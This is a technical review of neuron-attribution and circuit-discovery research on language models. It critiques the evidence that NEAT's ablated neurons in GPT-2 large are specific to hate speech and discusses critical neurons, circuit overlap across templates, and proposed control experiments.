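Kavuri and colleagues compared NEAT with per-example methods in only one experiment, on hate speech. They used each method to pick ten neurons in GPT-2 large, switched those neurons off, and had the model predict the last token of ten hateful Wikipedia comments. NEAT picked its ten neurons once, from the vector for hate. The seven other methods worked from single sentences, mostly with scores that Yu and Ananiadou had already compared in the same model.

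The results include the probability of the true last token, its logarithm, and its reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the model ranks the token first, 1/2 if it ranks it second, and so on. Lower numbers mean that the neurons had more effect. The averages over the test sentences were:

| Neurons selected by | Reciprocal rank | Probability | Log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEAT | 0.000065 | 0.0000053 | −12.196 |
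| Log-probability drop | 0.102 | 0.100 | −10.876 |
| Log probability from the neuron's output alone | 1.0 | 0.853 | −0.188 |
| Probability increase | 1.0 | 0.853 | −0.188 |
| Length of the output vector | 1.0 | 0.987 | −0.013 |
| Activation | 0.180 | 0.007 | −5.233 |
| Activation times length of the output vector | 0.95 | 0.396 | −1.14 |
| Activation times inverse rank of the right token | 0.180 | 0.007 | −5.233 |

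Kavuri and colleagues conclude that NEAT's neurons are strongly associated with hate speech and generalise across sentences, whereas neurons identified from a single sentence "fail to generalize". The figures partly support this. NEAT has the lowest value in every column, and its effect is about the same on all ten sentences. But the detailed results give little evidence that the per-example methods overfit, and no evidence that NEAT's neurons relate specifically to hate.

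### Per-example neurons on a second sentence

To test transfer, Kavuri and colleagues took neurons from two of the ten sentences, which they number 0 and 2. The table gives the probability of the right token after they switched the neurons off:

| Neurons selected by | From 0, tested on 0 | From 0, tested on 2 | From 2, tested on 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability drop | 0.000000487 | 0.000000545 | 0.000154 |
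| Log probability from the neuron's output alone | 0.4532 | 0.9967 | 0.5688 |
| Probability increase | 0.4532 | 0.9967 | 0.5688 |
| Length of the output vector | 0.9126 | 0.9999 | 0.9126 |
| Activation | 0.0011 | 0.0049 | 0.0049 |
| Activation times length | 0.0955 | 0.4328 | 0.0797 |
| Activation times inverse rank | 0.0011 | 0.0049 | 0.0011 |

The first column shows whether each method found neurons that matter on their own source sentence. The right token still ranked first for output-only log probability, probability increase and vector length, so these methods failed even where no transfer was needed. It also ranked first for activation times length, although its probability fell to about 10%.

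The vector-length method picks the same ten neurons for every sentence because each neuron's output vector is fixed. It therefore isn't a per-example method, and its two results for sentence 0 are identical. It can't overfit to a sentence, though it can still be a bad way to find important neurons.

Its weak effect is also unsurprising, since removing the neurons with the longest vectors made almost no difference in Yu and Ananiadou's experiment. Two studies of GPT-2 models, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) and *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024), describe "entropy neurons", which have long output vectors but little direct effect on individual tokens, and which mainly regulate how confident the model is. If the ten longest vectors in GPT-2 large belong to such neurons, switching them off would change the probabilities slightly but rarely change the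 top token. The size of a single weight is also a poor guide to its importance. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026), removing the largest weights had no effect on two models, whereas zeroing a few weights chosen by another method badly damaged all five models tested.

The seven rivals also amount to fewer than seven separate comparisons. Output-only log probability and probability increase have identical results, so they probably selected the same neurons, though the two scores gave slightly different results in Yu and Ananiadou's experiment. The two activation rows without vector length differ in only one entry. There, the activation method has the same value (0.0049), rank and log probability for two different test sentences, which may be a copying error.

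A fair test of transfer keeps the test sentence the same and changes only the source of the neurons, as the first and third columns do. The first two columns use different test sentences, and the last token of sentence 2 may be harder to disrupt. On sentence 0, neurons from sentence 2 did slightly more damage than the sentence's own neurons under activation times length, and exactly as much under activation times inverse rank. They did somewhat less under output-only log probability, leaving 57% instead of 45%.

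Log-probability drop, the strongest per-example method, was the only one in this comparison to become much less effective when its neurons were used on another sentence. On sentence 0, that sentence's own neurons reduced the right token's probability to 0.000000487, while neurons from sentence 2 reduced it to 0.000154, about 300 times higher. Sentence 2's neurons still pushed the token down to about 1,070th place. But neurons from sentence 0 were about as destructive on sentence 2 as on sentence 0, and they left the right token with only a seventh of the probability that NEAT's neurons left it.

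Kavuri and colleagues don't report how well the neurons from sentence 2 work on sentence 2 itself. The weaker transfer from sentence 2 to sentence 0 could therefore mean either that these neurons are specific to sentence 2 or that they are weaker on every sentence.

### The average and the spared sentence

The strong transfer in both directions is hard to reconcile with an average probability of 0.100 for log-probability drop. One possible explanation is that the right token kept a probability near 1 on one sentence and fell to near 0 on the rest. If the average covers ten sentences, the probabilities add up to about 1 and the reciprocal ranks to about 1.02, which fits this explanation.

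The log probabilities are also consistent with this. They add up to −108.8, and a token with a probability near 1 contributes almost nothing, so the other nine must average about −12.1, close to NEAT's average of −12.2. On those nine sentences, ten neurons from a single sentence would have done about as much damage as ten neurons from a vector built from 2,000 sentences.

This is an inference, since Kavuri and colleagues don't list the ten results or identify the source sentence behind the average. If they averaged over many pairs of source and test sentences, the exception would be one pair in ten. Either way, missing one case in ten is a real weakness for anyone who wants to suppress a behaviour reliably, but a much smaller one than it looks from the averages. The gap between 0.100 and 0.0000053 looks enormous because an average of probabilities depends almost entirely on its largest values.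 Judged by its average, the activation method (0.007) also beats log-probability drop, although it did far less damage on a typical sentence.

The per-example neurons have a suspiciously large effect. When Yu and Ananiadou removed their ten best neurons per sentence from the same model, the average log probability of the right token fell from −3.15 to −4.06, a drop in probability by a factor of about 2.5. In NEAT's test, with neurons chosen by supposedly the same method, the probability fell by a factor of more than a million on sentence 0.

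The two papers may not use the same score. Yu and Ananiadou's score leaves out the later layers, while Kavuri and colleagues define theirs as the drop in log probability when they ablate the neuron. If they ran the whole model for each ablation, their score would also pick up neurons that later layers depend on, including any that the model needs for every text.

This doesn't explain the different results for the activation method, which ranks neurons by the same quantity in both studies. Removing the ten most active neurons slightly raised the right token's probability in Yu and Ananiadou's experiment but lowered it to 0.7% in NEAT's. The texts or procedures must differ in some other way, and running both procedures on the same sentences would help to find the difference.

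### What a rank of 15,000 means

Kavuri and colleagues report one result per sentence for NEAT. Dividing 1 by the reciprocal rank gives the right token's position among the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. In order of rank, the ten results are:

| Sentence | Rank of the right token, rounded | Probability, per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,600 | 9.6 |
| 7 | 11,700 | 8.3 |
| 4 | 12,300 | 7.8 |
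| 1 | 12,800 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 14,800 | 5.3 |
| 8 | 15,600 | 5.4 |
| 9 | 16,700 | 4.6 |
| 6 | 17,100 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 17,900 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 19,000 | 3.4 |

(The row averages differ slightly from the averages Kavuri and colleagues give for NEAT, for instance 6.0 per million instead of 5.3.)

Uniform guessing would give each token a probability of 19.9 in a million. On all ten sentences, the damaged model gave the correct token less than half that probability.

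Before the ablation, the model probably gave the right token a probability close to 100%. Kavuri and colleagues ran the undamaged model but don't report its results. The nearest substitute is the vector-length row, where the neurons seem to matter least. In that row, the right token ranked first on every sentence, with an average probability of 98.7%.

Last tokens are rarely that predictable in ordinary prose. The ones in this test could be closing punctuation, or part of a phrase that a vandal pasted repeatedly, which the model only has to copy. This is a guess, because Kavuri and colleagues withheld the sentences for their content. If it is right, the test depends on the model's ability to punctuate or copy as much as on anything to do with hate.

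Removing a concept shouldn't have such an extreme effect. A model that had lost only its association with hateful language should still predict the right kind of word. Given a comment without its final insult, it might rank a milder noun first, and the insult might drop to tenth or hundredth place, but the insult shouldn't fall behind more than ten thousand tokens, most of which would make no sense there. If the last token is a full stop, losing the concept of hate should barely affect its rank.

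The table contains another sign of general damage. The probability falls almost steadily as the rank gets worse, as if all ten results came from one list of token probabilities. In a working model, the probability of the 15,000th token varies a lot with how concentrated the model's predictions are, so results from ten different sentences should scatter more. A model that gave nearly the same output for every input would produce this pattern. Ten results can't prove that this happened, but comparing the full outputs for two unrelated sentences would settle the question.

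Kavuri and colleagues take the consistency of these figures as proof that NEAT generalises. But we would expect the same consistency if the ten neurons were necessary for predicting any text. Telling these explanations apart requires results on neutral text, which they don't report for this experiment. They also don't report perplexity or results for random neurons.

The ten test sentences also appear to come from the 2,000 used to build the vector. This is probably a minor problem, since each contributes only one part in 2,000. A bigger problem is that NEAT uses 2,000 sentences and the methods it is compared with use one, so any advantage could come from the extra sentences and not from the vector. Averaging a per-example score over the same 2,000 sentences would separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

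### Neurons that every text needs

Some models do contain a few units whose loss makes the whole model fail. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for such units in 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They took one 30-token Wikipedia passage, added random noise to the input 100 times, and ranked units by how much their activations changed on average. They then switched units off in that order until the perplexity on the passage had risen at least tenfold.

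Switching off between 3 and 45 units was enough. A 70-billion-parameter model still ranked "Paris" first as the capital of France, with a probability of 0.46, after the first two units were switched off. Switching off the third lowered the probability to 0.000005 and the rank to 30,698. These figures are close to NEAT's, although nobody had searched for neurons related to Paris, capitals or France. Qin and colleagues tested three models on seven benchmarks, including mathematics, coding and factual questions, and every score fell to zero.

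These units come from a single passage and transfer to every text. Qin and colleagues report that they got the same units from any text longer than ten tokens, whatever its topic and in all five languages they tried. A per-example selection can therefore generalise completely without reflecting the meaning of the passage it came from.

The comparison with NEAT is limited because Qin and colleagues didn't test GPT-2, and most of their critical units seem to be dimensions of the feed-forward block's output, whereas NEAT switches off hidden neurons. Switching off hidden neurons did less harm. Without the ten highest-ranked ones, perplexity rose from 17.9 to 73.6 in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and from 13.5 to 16.5 in a 3-billion-parameter one. In the 1-billion-parameter model, perplexity stayed below 25 whichever three of the four critical units were switched off, but rose to about 1.6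 million when all four were. Testing a selection one neuron at a time would miss such an effect.

Random neurons are the usual control. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) describes a search for grammar neurons in a model with 458,752 neurons. Disabling the 5,228 selected neurons changed the part of speech of the next predicted word in 41.2% of cases, compared with 3.6% for the same number of random neurons in each layer. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* uses 3,000 random neurons as its control. NEAT's hate-speech test should have this control too, but it wouldn't be enough to show that NEAT's neurons are specific to hate. If ten of GPT-2 large's 184,320 neurons were critical for all text, a random set of ten would include one of them only about once in 1,800 draws. Disabling NEAT's neurons would then have a much larger effect than disabling random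 ones, even if NEAT's neurons weren't specific to hate.

Attention sinks could plausibly lead NEAT to pick such neurons. In many transformers, later tokens attend heavily to the first position, whatever token is there, and this pattern is called an attention sink. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traced it in GPT-2 small, where the first position received 56% of the attention from tokens in the second half of a text. The first layer's feed-forward block turns the vector that encodes the first position into a signal with a few very large values, and later attention heads respond to that signal. Swapping this signal with that of the second position reduced the attention to 3.5%, whereas zeroing the first token's embedding made almost no difference. The test texts included film reviews, mathematics problems and program code.

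NEAT's concept vector occupies the first position, so neurons that help build the large signal would be active for any concept. Removing one could change the size of the residual-stream vector, and the final normalisation would then rescale the scores of all words, including hateful ones. This would appear in NEAT's results as a strong effect on hate. The link is conjecture, because Ran-Milo and colleagues studied whole blocks in a smaller model. Checking which layers NEAT's ten neurons come from, and whether a neutral vector activates them as strongly, would show how likely the link is.

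### The same neurons for unrelated facts

A neuron can also rank high for every prompt without being critical. In *Darkness Visible* (April 2026), Peter Balogh applied Dai and colleagues' score to only the last layer of GPT-2 small and found eight such neurons, which kept recurring across unrelated facts. On average, 7.3 of the top 20 neurons for each prompt belonged to a group of 27 that he had linked to general prediction, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. Balogh concedes that this baseline is too low, since both groups consist of influential neurons.

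When Balogh zeroed the top 20 neurons, the right answer's probability rose by an average of 8 percentage points, and the rise came from 17 of the 20 prompts. His explanation is that these neurons push the model towards common words such as "the" and "in" after attention has already supplied the fact, so removing them makes the right answer more likely. For five pairs of prompts, he also copied the top 20 activations from a prompt about one country's capital into a prompt about another's, but this never transferred the fact. He treats that test as an illustration because it is so small.

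When Balogh switched off 20 of his 27 neurons at once, perplexity rose from 31.79 to only 32.44, so these neurons don't behave like the units Qin and colleagues found. If NEAT had merely picked neurons of this kind, we shouldn't expect ablating them to destroy the model's predictions. NEAT's ablation results look more like those of removing critical units.

Balogh's finding seems to conflict with the low overlap in other studies. Dai and colleagues found that unrelated facts shared almost no neurons, and Chen and colleagues found little overlap even between rewordings of one fact. Balogh didn't apply Dai and colleagues' vote across prompts, but that can't explain the difference, because a neuron selected for every prompt would pass any vote and still appear for unrelated facts.

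The different cutoffs are a better explanation. Balogh kept the top 20 of 3,072 neurons in one layer, however small their scores. Dai and colleagues kept neurons from all layers that reached a fifth of the highest score on the prompt. A neuron with a small but steady score could therefore be in Balogh's top 20 on every prompt without ever reaching their threshold. If his ranking also ignored the sign of the scores, it would include neurons that suppress the answer, which Dai and colleagues' positive threshold excludes. The model matters too, since Dai and colleagues studied BERT, and Balogh found no comparable group in any other layer of GPT-2 small. His result shows that a high rank across prompts can reflect a general role, but not how common this is elsewhere.

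### An experiment that would decide

A larger study has already run the kind of specificity test that NEAT's comparison lacks. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) examined six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks from four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they scored the neurons on pairs of almost identical problems with different answers and selected the top 0.1%. They then disrupted one task's neurons while the model did another task, for all 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks.

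Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average when both tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5% when they didn't. The neurons for language tasks were the most specific, as accuracy fell by 20.4% on other language tasks and by less than 0.5% elsewhere. Combining per-example scores over a task can therefore select neurons that matter for related tasks but have little effect on others. However, a domain is much broader than a concept such as hate. GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, showed only a division between language tasks and all others.

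The same cross-table would work for concepts in GPT-2 large. An experiment could go as follows:

1. Take 2,000 hateful comments for selecting neurons, and keep several hundred others for testing. Add neutral comments of similar length on which the undamaged model is about equally confident.
2. Select ten neurons from one sentence, and repeat this for a few hundred different sentences. Use the same score to select ten by the mean over all 2,000 comments, and ten more by the mean minus the standard deviation. Select another ten with NEAT.
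3. As controls, select ten random neurons from the same layers, ten with the highest mean score on neutral comments, and ten with NEAT's hateful word list but a vector built from neutral comments.
4. Switch off each set and measure the fall in log probability for hateful words and for ordinary words in the held-out comments, and for all words in the neutral ones. For the single-sentence sets, measure the effect on the source sentence too.
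5. Repeat the procedure for at least one other concept, and test each concept's neurons on the other's sentences.

A simple measure of specificity is the fall for hateful words minus the fall for ordinary words. A set of neurons that lowers both by 12 would score 0, while a set that lowers hateful words by 3 and ordinary words by 0.2 would score 2.8, although NEAT's published test would rank the second set far behind the first. Stronger interventions tend to lower both kinds of words more, so the comparison should also include stepwise reductions in activation, not only switching the neurons off, and should match the sets on damage to neutral text.

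The competing explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Single-sentence neurons overfit, and pooling corrects this | They have a large effect on their source and a small one on held-out comments, while the pooled neurons lower hateful words on both |
| The global vector adds something beyond more data | At equal damage to neutral text, NEAT's neurons lower held-out hateful words more than the neurons with the highest mean scores |
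| Neurons belong to the wording | Single-sentence neurons work on their source, but neither the pooled neurons nor NEAT's have much specific effect on new comments |
| NEAT selects neurons that every text needs | Ordinary words suffer as much as hateful ones, and a neutral vector leads to many of the same neurons |

More than one row could be right. For example, NEAT might pick three general neurons and seven that respond to insults, so researchers should also test subsets of the ten. The first step is to switch off NEAT's ten neurons and measure perplexity on a few thousand tokens of ordinary text, which doesn't require any of the other selections. If perplexity hardly changes, a general breakdown no longer explains NEAT's result, and the result becomes much stronger evidence that a global vector can find neurons for a concept.

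## Whether differences between sentences are noise or different mechanisms

A transfer test can show that a selection fails on new sentences, but not why. Averaging over more sentences corrects the selection if single-sentence scores are noisy samples of a steady quantity, but not if the model uses different parts for different wordings.

Most of the evidence on this question concerns connections in circuits, not single neurons. A connection, or edge, carries the output of one component (an attention head or a whole feed-forward block) to another. In GPT-2 small, each feed-forward block has 3,072 neurons, so an edge between two blocks carries the combined output of all the neurons in the first.

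The same statistical reasoning applies to neurons, but the figures for edge overlap don't directly measure neuron overlap. Two wordings that share an edge may use different neurons at either end of it, and circuits with no edge in common can use the same neurons if the blocks send their output to different places.

### The spread of exact effects

Méloux and colleagues treat importance as an expected value and measured how widely single-input scores scatter around it. They used activation patching from a contrasting prompt to compute the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on each input for two tasks. In one, the model completes a sentence such as "Then, Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a drink to" with the recipient's name. In the other, it completes a span of years with a year later than the first.

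The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often close to half the size of its mean. The effects are exact, so this spread comes from the inputs and the choice of contrasting prompts, not from approximation error.

They then repeated the measurement with edge attribution patching, which estimates an edge's effect by multiplying a gradient by a difference in activations. The standard deviation now often exceeded the mean. The approximation therefore adds its own noise, which a better estimator could remove.

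A coefficient of 0.5 is compatible with either explanation. It could belong to an edge that always contributes, with an effect that usually lies between 0.5 and 1.5 times its mean. It could also belong to an edge that has the same effect on 80% of inputs and none on the other 20%. In general, an edge that works equally well on a share p of inputs and not at all on the rest has:

coefficient of variation = √((1 − p) / p)

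A coefficient of 1 would correspond to an edge that the model uses on exactly half of its inputs. A histogram of the individual scores would help distinguish the cases, since an edge that is either on or off produces two peaks.

### How many sentences an average needs

If the sentences are independent draws from one distribution, the standard error of the mean score over N sentences is σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of the individual scores. Reducing this error to 10% of the mean requires N = (coefficient of variation / 0.1)² sentences.

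Selecting neurons takes more data than estimating a single score, because the researcher has to rank them. Suppose two neurons have means that differ by 10%, with independent scores and equal standard deviations. For the difference to equal twice its standard error, N must be eight times as large:

| Coefficient of variation | Sentences for a standard error of 10% | Sentences to rank two neurons 10% apart |
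|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 200 |
| 1 | 100 | 800 |
| 2 | 400 | 3,200 |

Dai and colleagues had about nine prompts per fact. If the coefficient of variation is 1, the standard error is then a third of the mean. That is precise enough to find a neuron that scores far above the rest, but neurons near the cutoff will enter and leave the selection by chance.

The formula applies only to sentences like those in the sample. If a neuron contributes 2 on half of all templates and 0 on the rest, its mean over all templates is 1. But a thousand sentences from one template would give a mean of 2 or 0, with almost no standard error. For differences between templates, the relevant sample size is the number of templates.

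### Overlap after resampling and after paraphrase

Méloux and colleagues next examined how the spread in scores affects the circuits researchers select. They added subject-verb agreement as a third task, and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B as models. They found circuits with EAP-IG, which combines edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. To measure the effect of sampling, they drew 100 bootstrap datasets with replacement from the original examples, found a circuit on each and computed the Jaccard index for every pair of circuits. In separate runs, they generated new datasets for the same task or paraphrased the prompts.

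The average overlap was 0.56 after resampling, 0.79 with fresh datasets and 0.80 after paraphrasing. These averages cover different tasks, because nobody paraphrased the agreement prompts. The five combinations of model and task that have all three results compare as follows:

| Model and task | Resampled | Fresh dataset | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base, years | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
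| Llama instruction-tuned, years | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Llama base, recipients | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama instruction-tuned, recipients | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| GPT-2 small, recipients | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Average | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

New wordings changed the circuits less than resampling the same sentences did. This would favour the noise explanation if the two conditions were otherwise alike, but they probably weren't, because the resampled circuits also matched the full model much less closely. On the recipient task, the resampled circuits for the base Llama model disagreed with the full model on 66% of inputs, compared with 16% for the paraphrased ones, and a bootstrap alone shouldn't quadruple the error. Also, if each paraphrased dataset mixed several wordings, the averaged circuits would resemble each other even if every wording had its own circuit.

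Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that a circuit needs an overlap of at least 0.8 under resampling to be called stable. Of their eight combinations of model and task, only GPT-2 small on agreement meets this threshold. Its overlap is 1.00, and its circuit appears to consist of a single edge.

Circuits can also overlap little and still share a stable core. Méloux and colleagues collected 330 circuits for the years task in GPT-2 small, varying the data and the method's settings. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, and the most frequent one appeared in 91.5% of them. They acknowledge that a measure giving more weight to important edges might reveal a stable core surrounded by edges that vary from circuit to circuit.

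### A score that follows the activation

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) attributes part of the resampling noise to how EAP-IG computes its scores. The method moves the model's input in small steps from the contrasting prompt to the actual one. At each step, it takes the gradient of the output with respect to an activation. It then multiplies the average of these gradients by the activation's total change. Every step therefore has the same weight, even though the activation may change very little in one step and a lot in the next.

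Conductance, an existing score that they adapted to circuits, weights each gradient by how far the activation moves during that step:

conductance = g₀(a₁ − a₀) + g₁(a₂ − a₁) + … + g₍K−1₎(a₍K₎ − a₍K−1₎)

In this formula, aₖ is the activation after k of the K steps, and gₖ is the gradient at that point. Their proof that the two scores can rank units differently uses a small example. One activation rises by 1/3, 1 and 1/3 over three equal stretches of the path, with gradients of 1, 0 and 1, so it changes the output by 2/3. A second activation rises steadily from 0 to 3 with a gradient of 1/3, so it changes the output by 1 and should rank higher.

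Conductance gives the first activation 2/3 and the second 1, which are the correct values. Integrated gradients gives the first 5/3 × 2/3 = 1.11 and the second 3 × 1/3 = 1, which reverses their order. (The paper prints both integrated gradients scores three times as large, which doesn't affect the ranking.) The error arises because most of the first activation's change happens where it has no effect on the output.

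The correction doesn't change the scores in the knowledge-neuron method of Dai and colleagues, because that method raises one neuron's activation directly, in equal steps. The correction matters when a method changes the whole input or scales many neurons together.

To test stability, Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 sentences from about 10,000 and found a circuit for each set. They did this for the same three tasks in two GPT-2 and two Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. The circuits found with conductance overlapped as much as or more than those found with EAP-IG, and they reproduced the model's behaviour about as well. At least some of the variation under resampling therefore comes from the estimator. However, they ran this comparison within each template because they had found that templates differed too much to combine.

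### Circuits that split by template

Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement sentences in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups that matched the sentence templates. Circuits in the same group overlapped substantially but shared almost nothing with those in the other group.

Sampling noise can't easily explain this pattern. If single-sentence scores were too noisy to reveal a circuit, overlap would be low even between sentences of the same template, but overlap within groups is high. Many comparisons of rewordings lack this baseline. This result is the strongest evidence that the mechanisms differ, at least in structure.

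The templates differ in more than wording, though. In "The teachers the parents", the next verb must agree with "parents", the noun directly before it. In "The senators like to watch television shows and", it must agree with "senators", so the model has to retain that noun's grammatical number across several words. Two ways of stating that Dublin is the capital of Ireland need not differ so much in structure.

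Wu and colleagues also used these two sentences to test whether a circuit found on one sentence works on another. The two circuits had 754 and 712 edges, with a Jaccard index of 0.126. On the teachers sentence, the full model gave plural verbs 0.120 more probability than singular ones. The circuit from the senators sentence favoured the wrong verb form, giving singular verbs 0.224 more probability than plural ones.

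In the reverse test, the circuit from the teachers sentence still gave plural verbs a lead of 0.257 on the senators sentence, compared with 0.336 for that sentence's own circuit and 0.353 for the full model. Transfer therefore failed in one direction and worked fairly well in the other, although the overlap was equally low in both. Running the test on all pairs of templates would show which outcome is typical.

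From the split between templates, Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, since nobody can list every template. They also asked whether sparse training, which forces most of a model's weights to zero, would make the model reuse one circuit. They compared sparse and dense models on two programming tasks, choosing the right closing quotation mark and telling "else" from "elif". Each circuit kept about 5.2% of the edges. The average overlap between templates was:

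| Model | Quotation marks | Else or elif |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.369 | 0.393 |
| Sparse, 14.8 million nonzero weights | 0.306 | 0.363 |
| Sparse, 3.7 million | 0.312 | 0.392 |
| Sparse, 0.9 million | 0.342 | 0.450 |

The sparse model with 3.7 million weights is the closest match to the dense one in prediction error, and its templates overlap no more than the dense model's. Overlap rises as the number of weights falls, but so does the overlap between circuits for the two different tasks, perhaps because a smaller network has fewer edges to choose from. All the overlap values are far above the 0.027 or so expected from two random selections of this size, so templates in these models share a good deal of their circuits.

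Variation between sentences can also come from the measurement. Wu and colleagues calculate a circuit's error on a sentence as the gap between its effect and the full model's effect, divided by the full model's effect. If the contrasting prompts shift the full model's output by 0.8 and the circuit's by 0.6, the error is 0.25. If the shifts are 0.01 and 0.21, the absolute gap is still 0.2, but the error is 20. One agreement sentence had an error of about 20, although most sentences from its template had low errors. Across sentences, large errors tended to occur where the full model's effect was small. Neuron studies that report relative changes in probability can have the same problem, so they should report the absolute changes too.

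### Different circuits with the same effect

Two circuits can share few edges and still perform the same function. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested for this by changing a task's words but not its structure. Each prompt contains five tokens, a target, ten unrelated tokens, and then the first five tokens again. The model has to repeat the target.

They drew the tokens of each sequence from one of four bands, defined by how often tokens occur in the training data. A fifth condition mixed the bands in their natural proportions. They built three independent datasets per condition and found one circuit for each dataset in each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits. They used ACDC, which removes an edge whenever doing so changes the output by less than a threshold.

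Many edges appeared for only one condition. To find out whether such edges served a special purpose, Bayat Makou and colleagues began with the edges common to all five conditions, added those specific to one condition, and measured the gain in accuracy on every condition:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the edges' own condition

A value of 1 means the added edges help equally everywhere, and a value near 0 means they help only where the search found them.

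| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on own condition | Gain on others | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.122 | 0.099 | 81% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.304 | 0.282 | 93% |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.450 | 0.434 | 96% |
| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.513 | 0.485 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.756 | 0.733 | 97% |

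Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by at most 0.028. The overlap columns show that using a single circuit per band would have been misleading. In the largest model, circuits from different bands had a Jaccard index of only 0.366, but two circuits from the same band overlapped barely more. Between 87% and 93% of the edges that seemed specific to a condition appeared in only one of its three runs.

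The edges shared by at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the common core and the full circuit in every model above 70 million parameters. The common core, the edges shared by all five, performed much worse, recovering only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in the largest model. When several edges can substitute for each other, requiring an edge to appear in every condition discards them all, while requiring only a majority can keep enough to do the task. The same could happen when neurons are selected by a vote across prompts, so finding no neurons common to every prompt wouldn't prove that each wording has its own mechanism.

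Bayat Makou and colleagues also took the residual stream at the last position of one sequence, inserted it into another, and checked whether the model then gave the first sequence's target. Pythia-1.4b did so in 97.2% of cases when the sequences came from different bands and 96.8% when they came from the same band. Later layers could therefore use states from different bands interchangeably.

To check that the method could detect a known difference in mechanism, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from a memorised table after another. In six of the models, ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention and that answering from the table depended on feed-forward blocks. The overlap was 0.789 between circuits for the same rule and 0.211 between circuits for different rules. Transfer efficiency between the rules was −0.056, so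 edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can evidently detect a difference in mechanism, at least one this large.

Even so, the circuits in the main experiment were not fully interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92.1% accuracy on the two more common bands, but circuits from the common bands reached only 71.7% on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the gap to circuit size, because the circuits for rare tokens had more edges.

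A small accuracy advantage of 0.016 to 0.029 on the home condition also remained in all five models. It disappeared when the excluded edges were zeroed instead of replaced with activations from a corrupted prompt. But zeroing left the three larger models almost unable to do the task, so it could hardly have revealed an advantage in those models.

This work answers Wu and colleagues only in part, because it varies word frequency rather than the wording of a statement, and the split they found was between sentence patterns. Its closest test of a template change removes the ten unrelated tokens from the copying task. Circuits for the two versions in Pythia-160m had an overlap of 0.539 and a transfer efficiency of 96.7%. On subject-verb agreement, transfer efficiency was 94% to 99% between frequency bands matched for word length, but every sentence followed the same six-token pattern.

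### The form of a single neuron's effect

The evidence on individual neurons comes from Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*. They tested two BERT models and five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on factual questions from MyriadLAMA, a dataset that phrases each fact in several ways. They raised and lowered the activations of randomly chosen neurons in small steps and recorded the probability of the right answer.

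They called a neuron linear if the change in probability correlated with the change in activation at 0.95 or higher, for activation shifts of up to 2 in either direction. Between 92% and 97% of neurons met this standard in six of the models, but only 65% did in Qwen2.5-7B. They call the slope of the line the neuron empirical gradient.

Linearity was widespread across prompts and layers, so the form of the effect is mostly stable. But Zhao and colleagues report that the slope varies enough from prompt to prompt to limit its use for editing a skill that must work on many inputs.

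For a linear neuron, slope times activation closely matches the ablation score if the linear range includes zero. A neuron with an activation of 2 and a slope of 0.03 contributes 0.06 to the probability. If either the activation or the slope falls to a sixth of its value, the contribution falls to 0.01. Measuring the activation and the slope on each rewording would show which one accounts for the differences Chen and colleagues found.

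Stable linearity is weak evidence for a stable mechanism, because almost any smooth function looks straight over a short enough range. Zhao and colleagues themselves explain the linearity this way. They also sampled neurons at random, and most neurons have little effect. The few that attribution methods select have large effects and are more likely to reach the point where the probability levels off.

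Their results indicate how much error the scoring methods add for single neurons. The size of the ordinary gradient, which takes one backward pass to compute, correlated with the size of the measured slope at 0.96 on average. Integrated gradients correlated with the slope at 0.72 to 0.74 in BERT and 0.29 to 0.59 in the four larger models where they tested it. These lower correlations don't necessarily mean that integrated gradients is inaccurate, since it estimates the neuron's whole contribution rather than the slope. The 0.96 correlation suggests that much of the variation in slope between prompts is real, at least for the small changes they studied, and that better gradient estimates wouldn't remove it.

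A change in slope between sentences doesn't imply a different mechanism. Like Yu and Ananiadou's score, the slope depends on the probability that other components have already given the answer. If they raise that probability from 0.5 to 0.9, its slope with respect to the answer's logit drops from 0.25 to 0.09, even though the neuron changes the logit by the same amount as before. Measuring the slope of the logit instead of the probability would remove this effect.

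### An experiment with repeated templates

When circuits for sentences of the same pattern overlap little, the cause is often a noisy search or interchangeable edges, as the copying experiments show. Agreement circuits for different patterns differ by more than noise would predict, but the evidence that they also work differently comes from a single pair of sentences. It is not yet known whether rewording a fact is more like changing the sentence within a pattern or changing the pattern.

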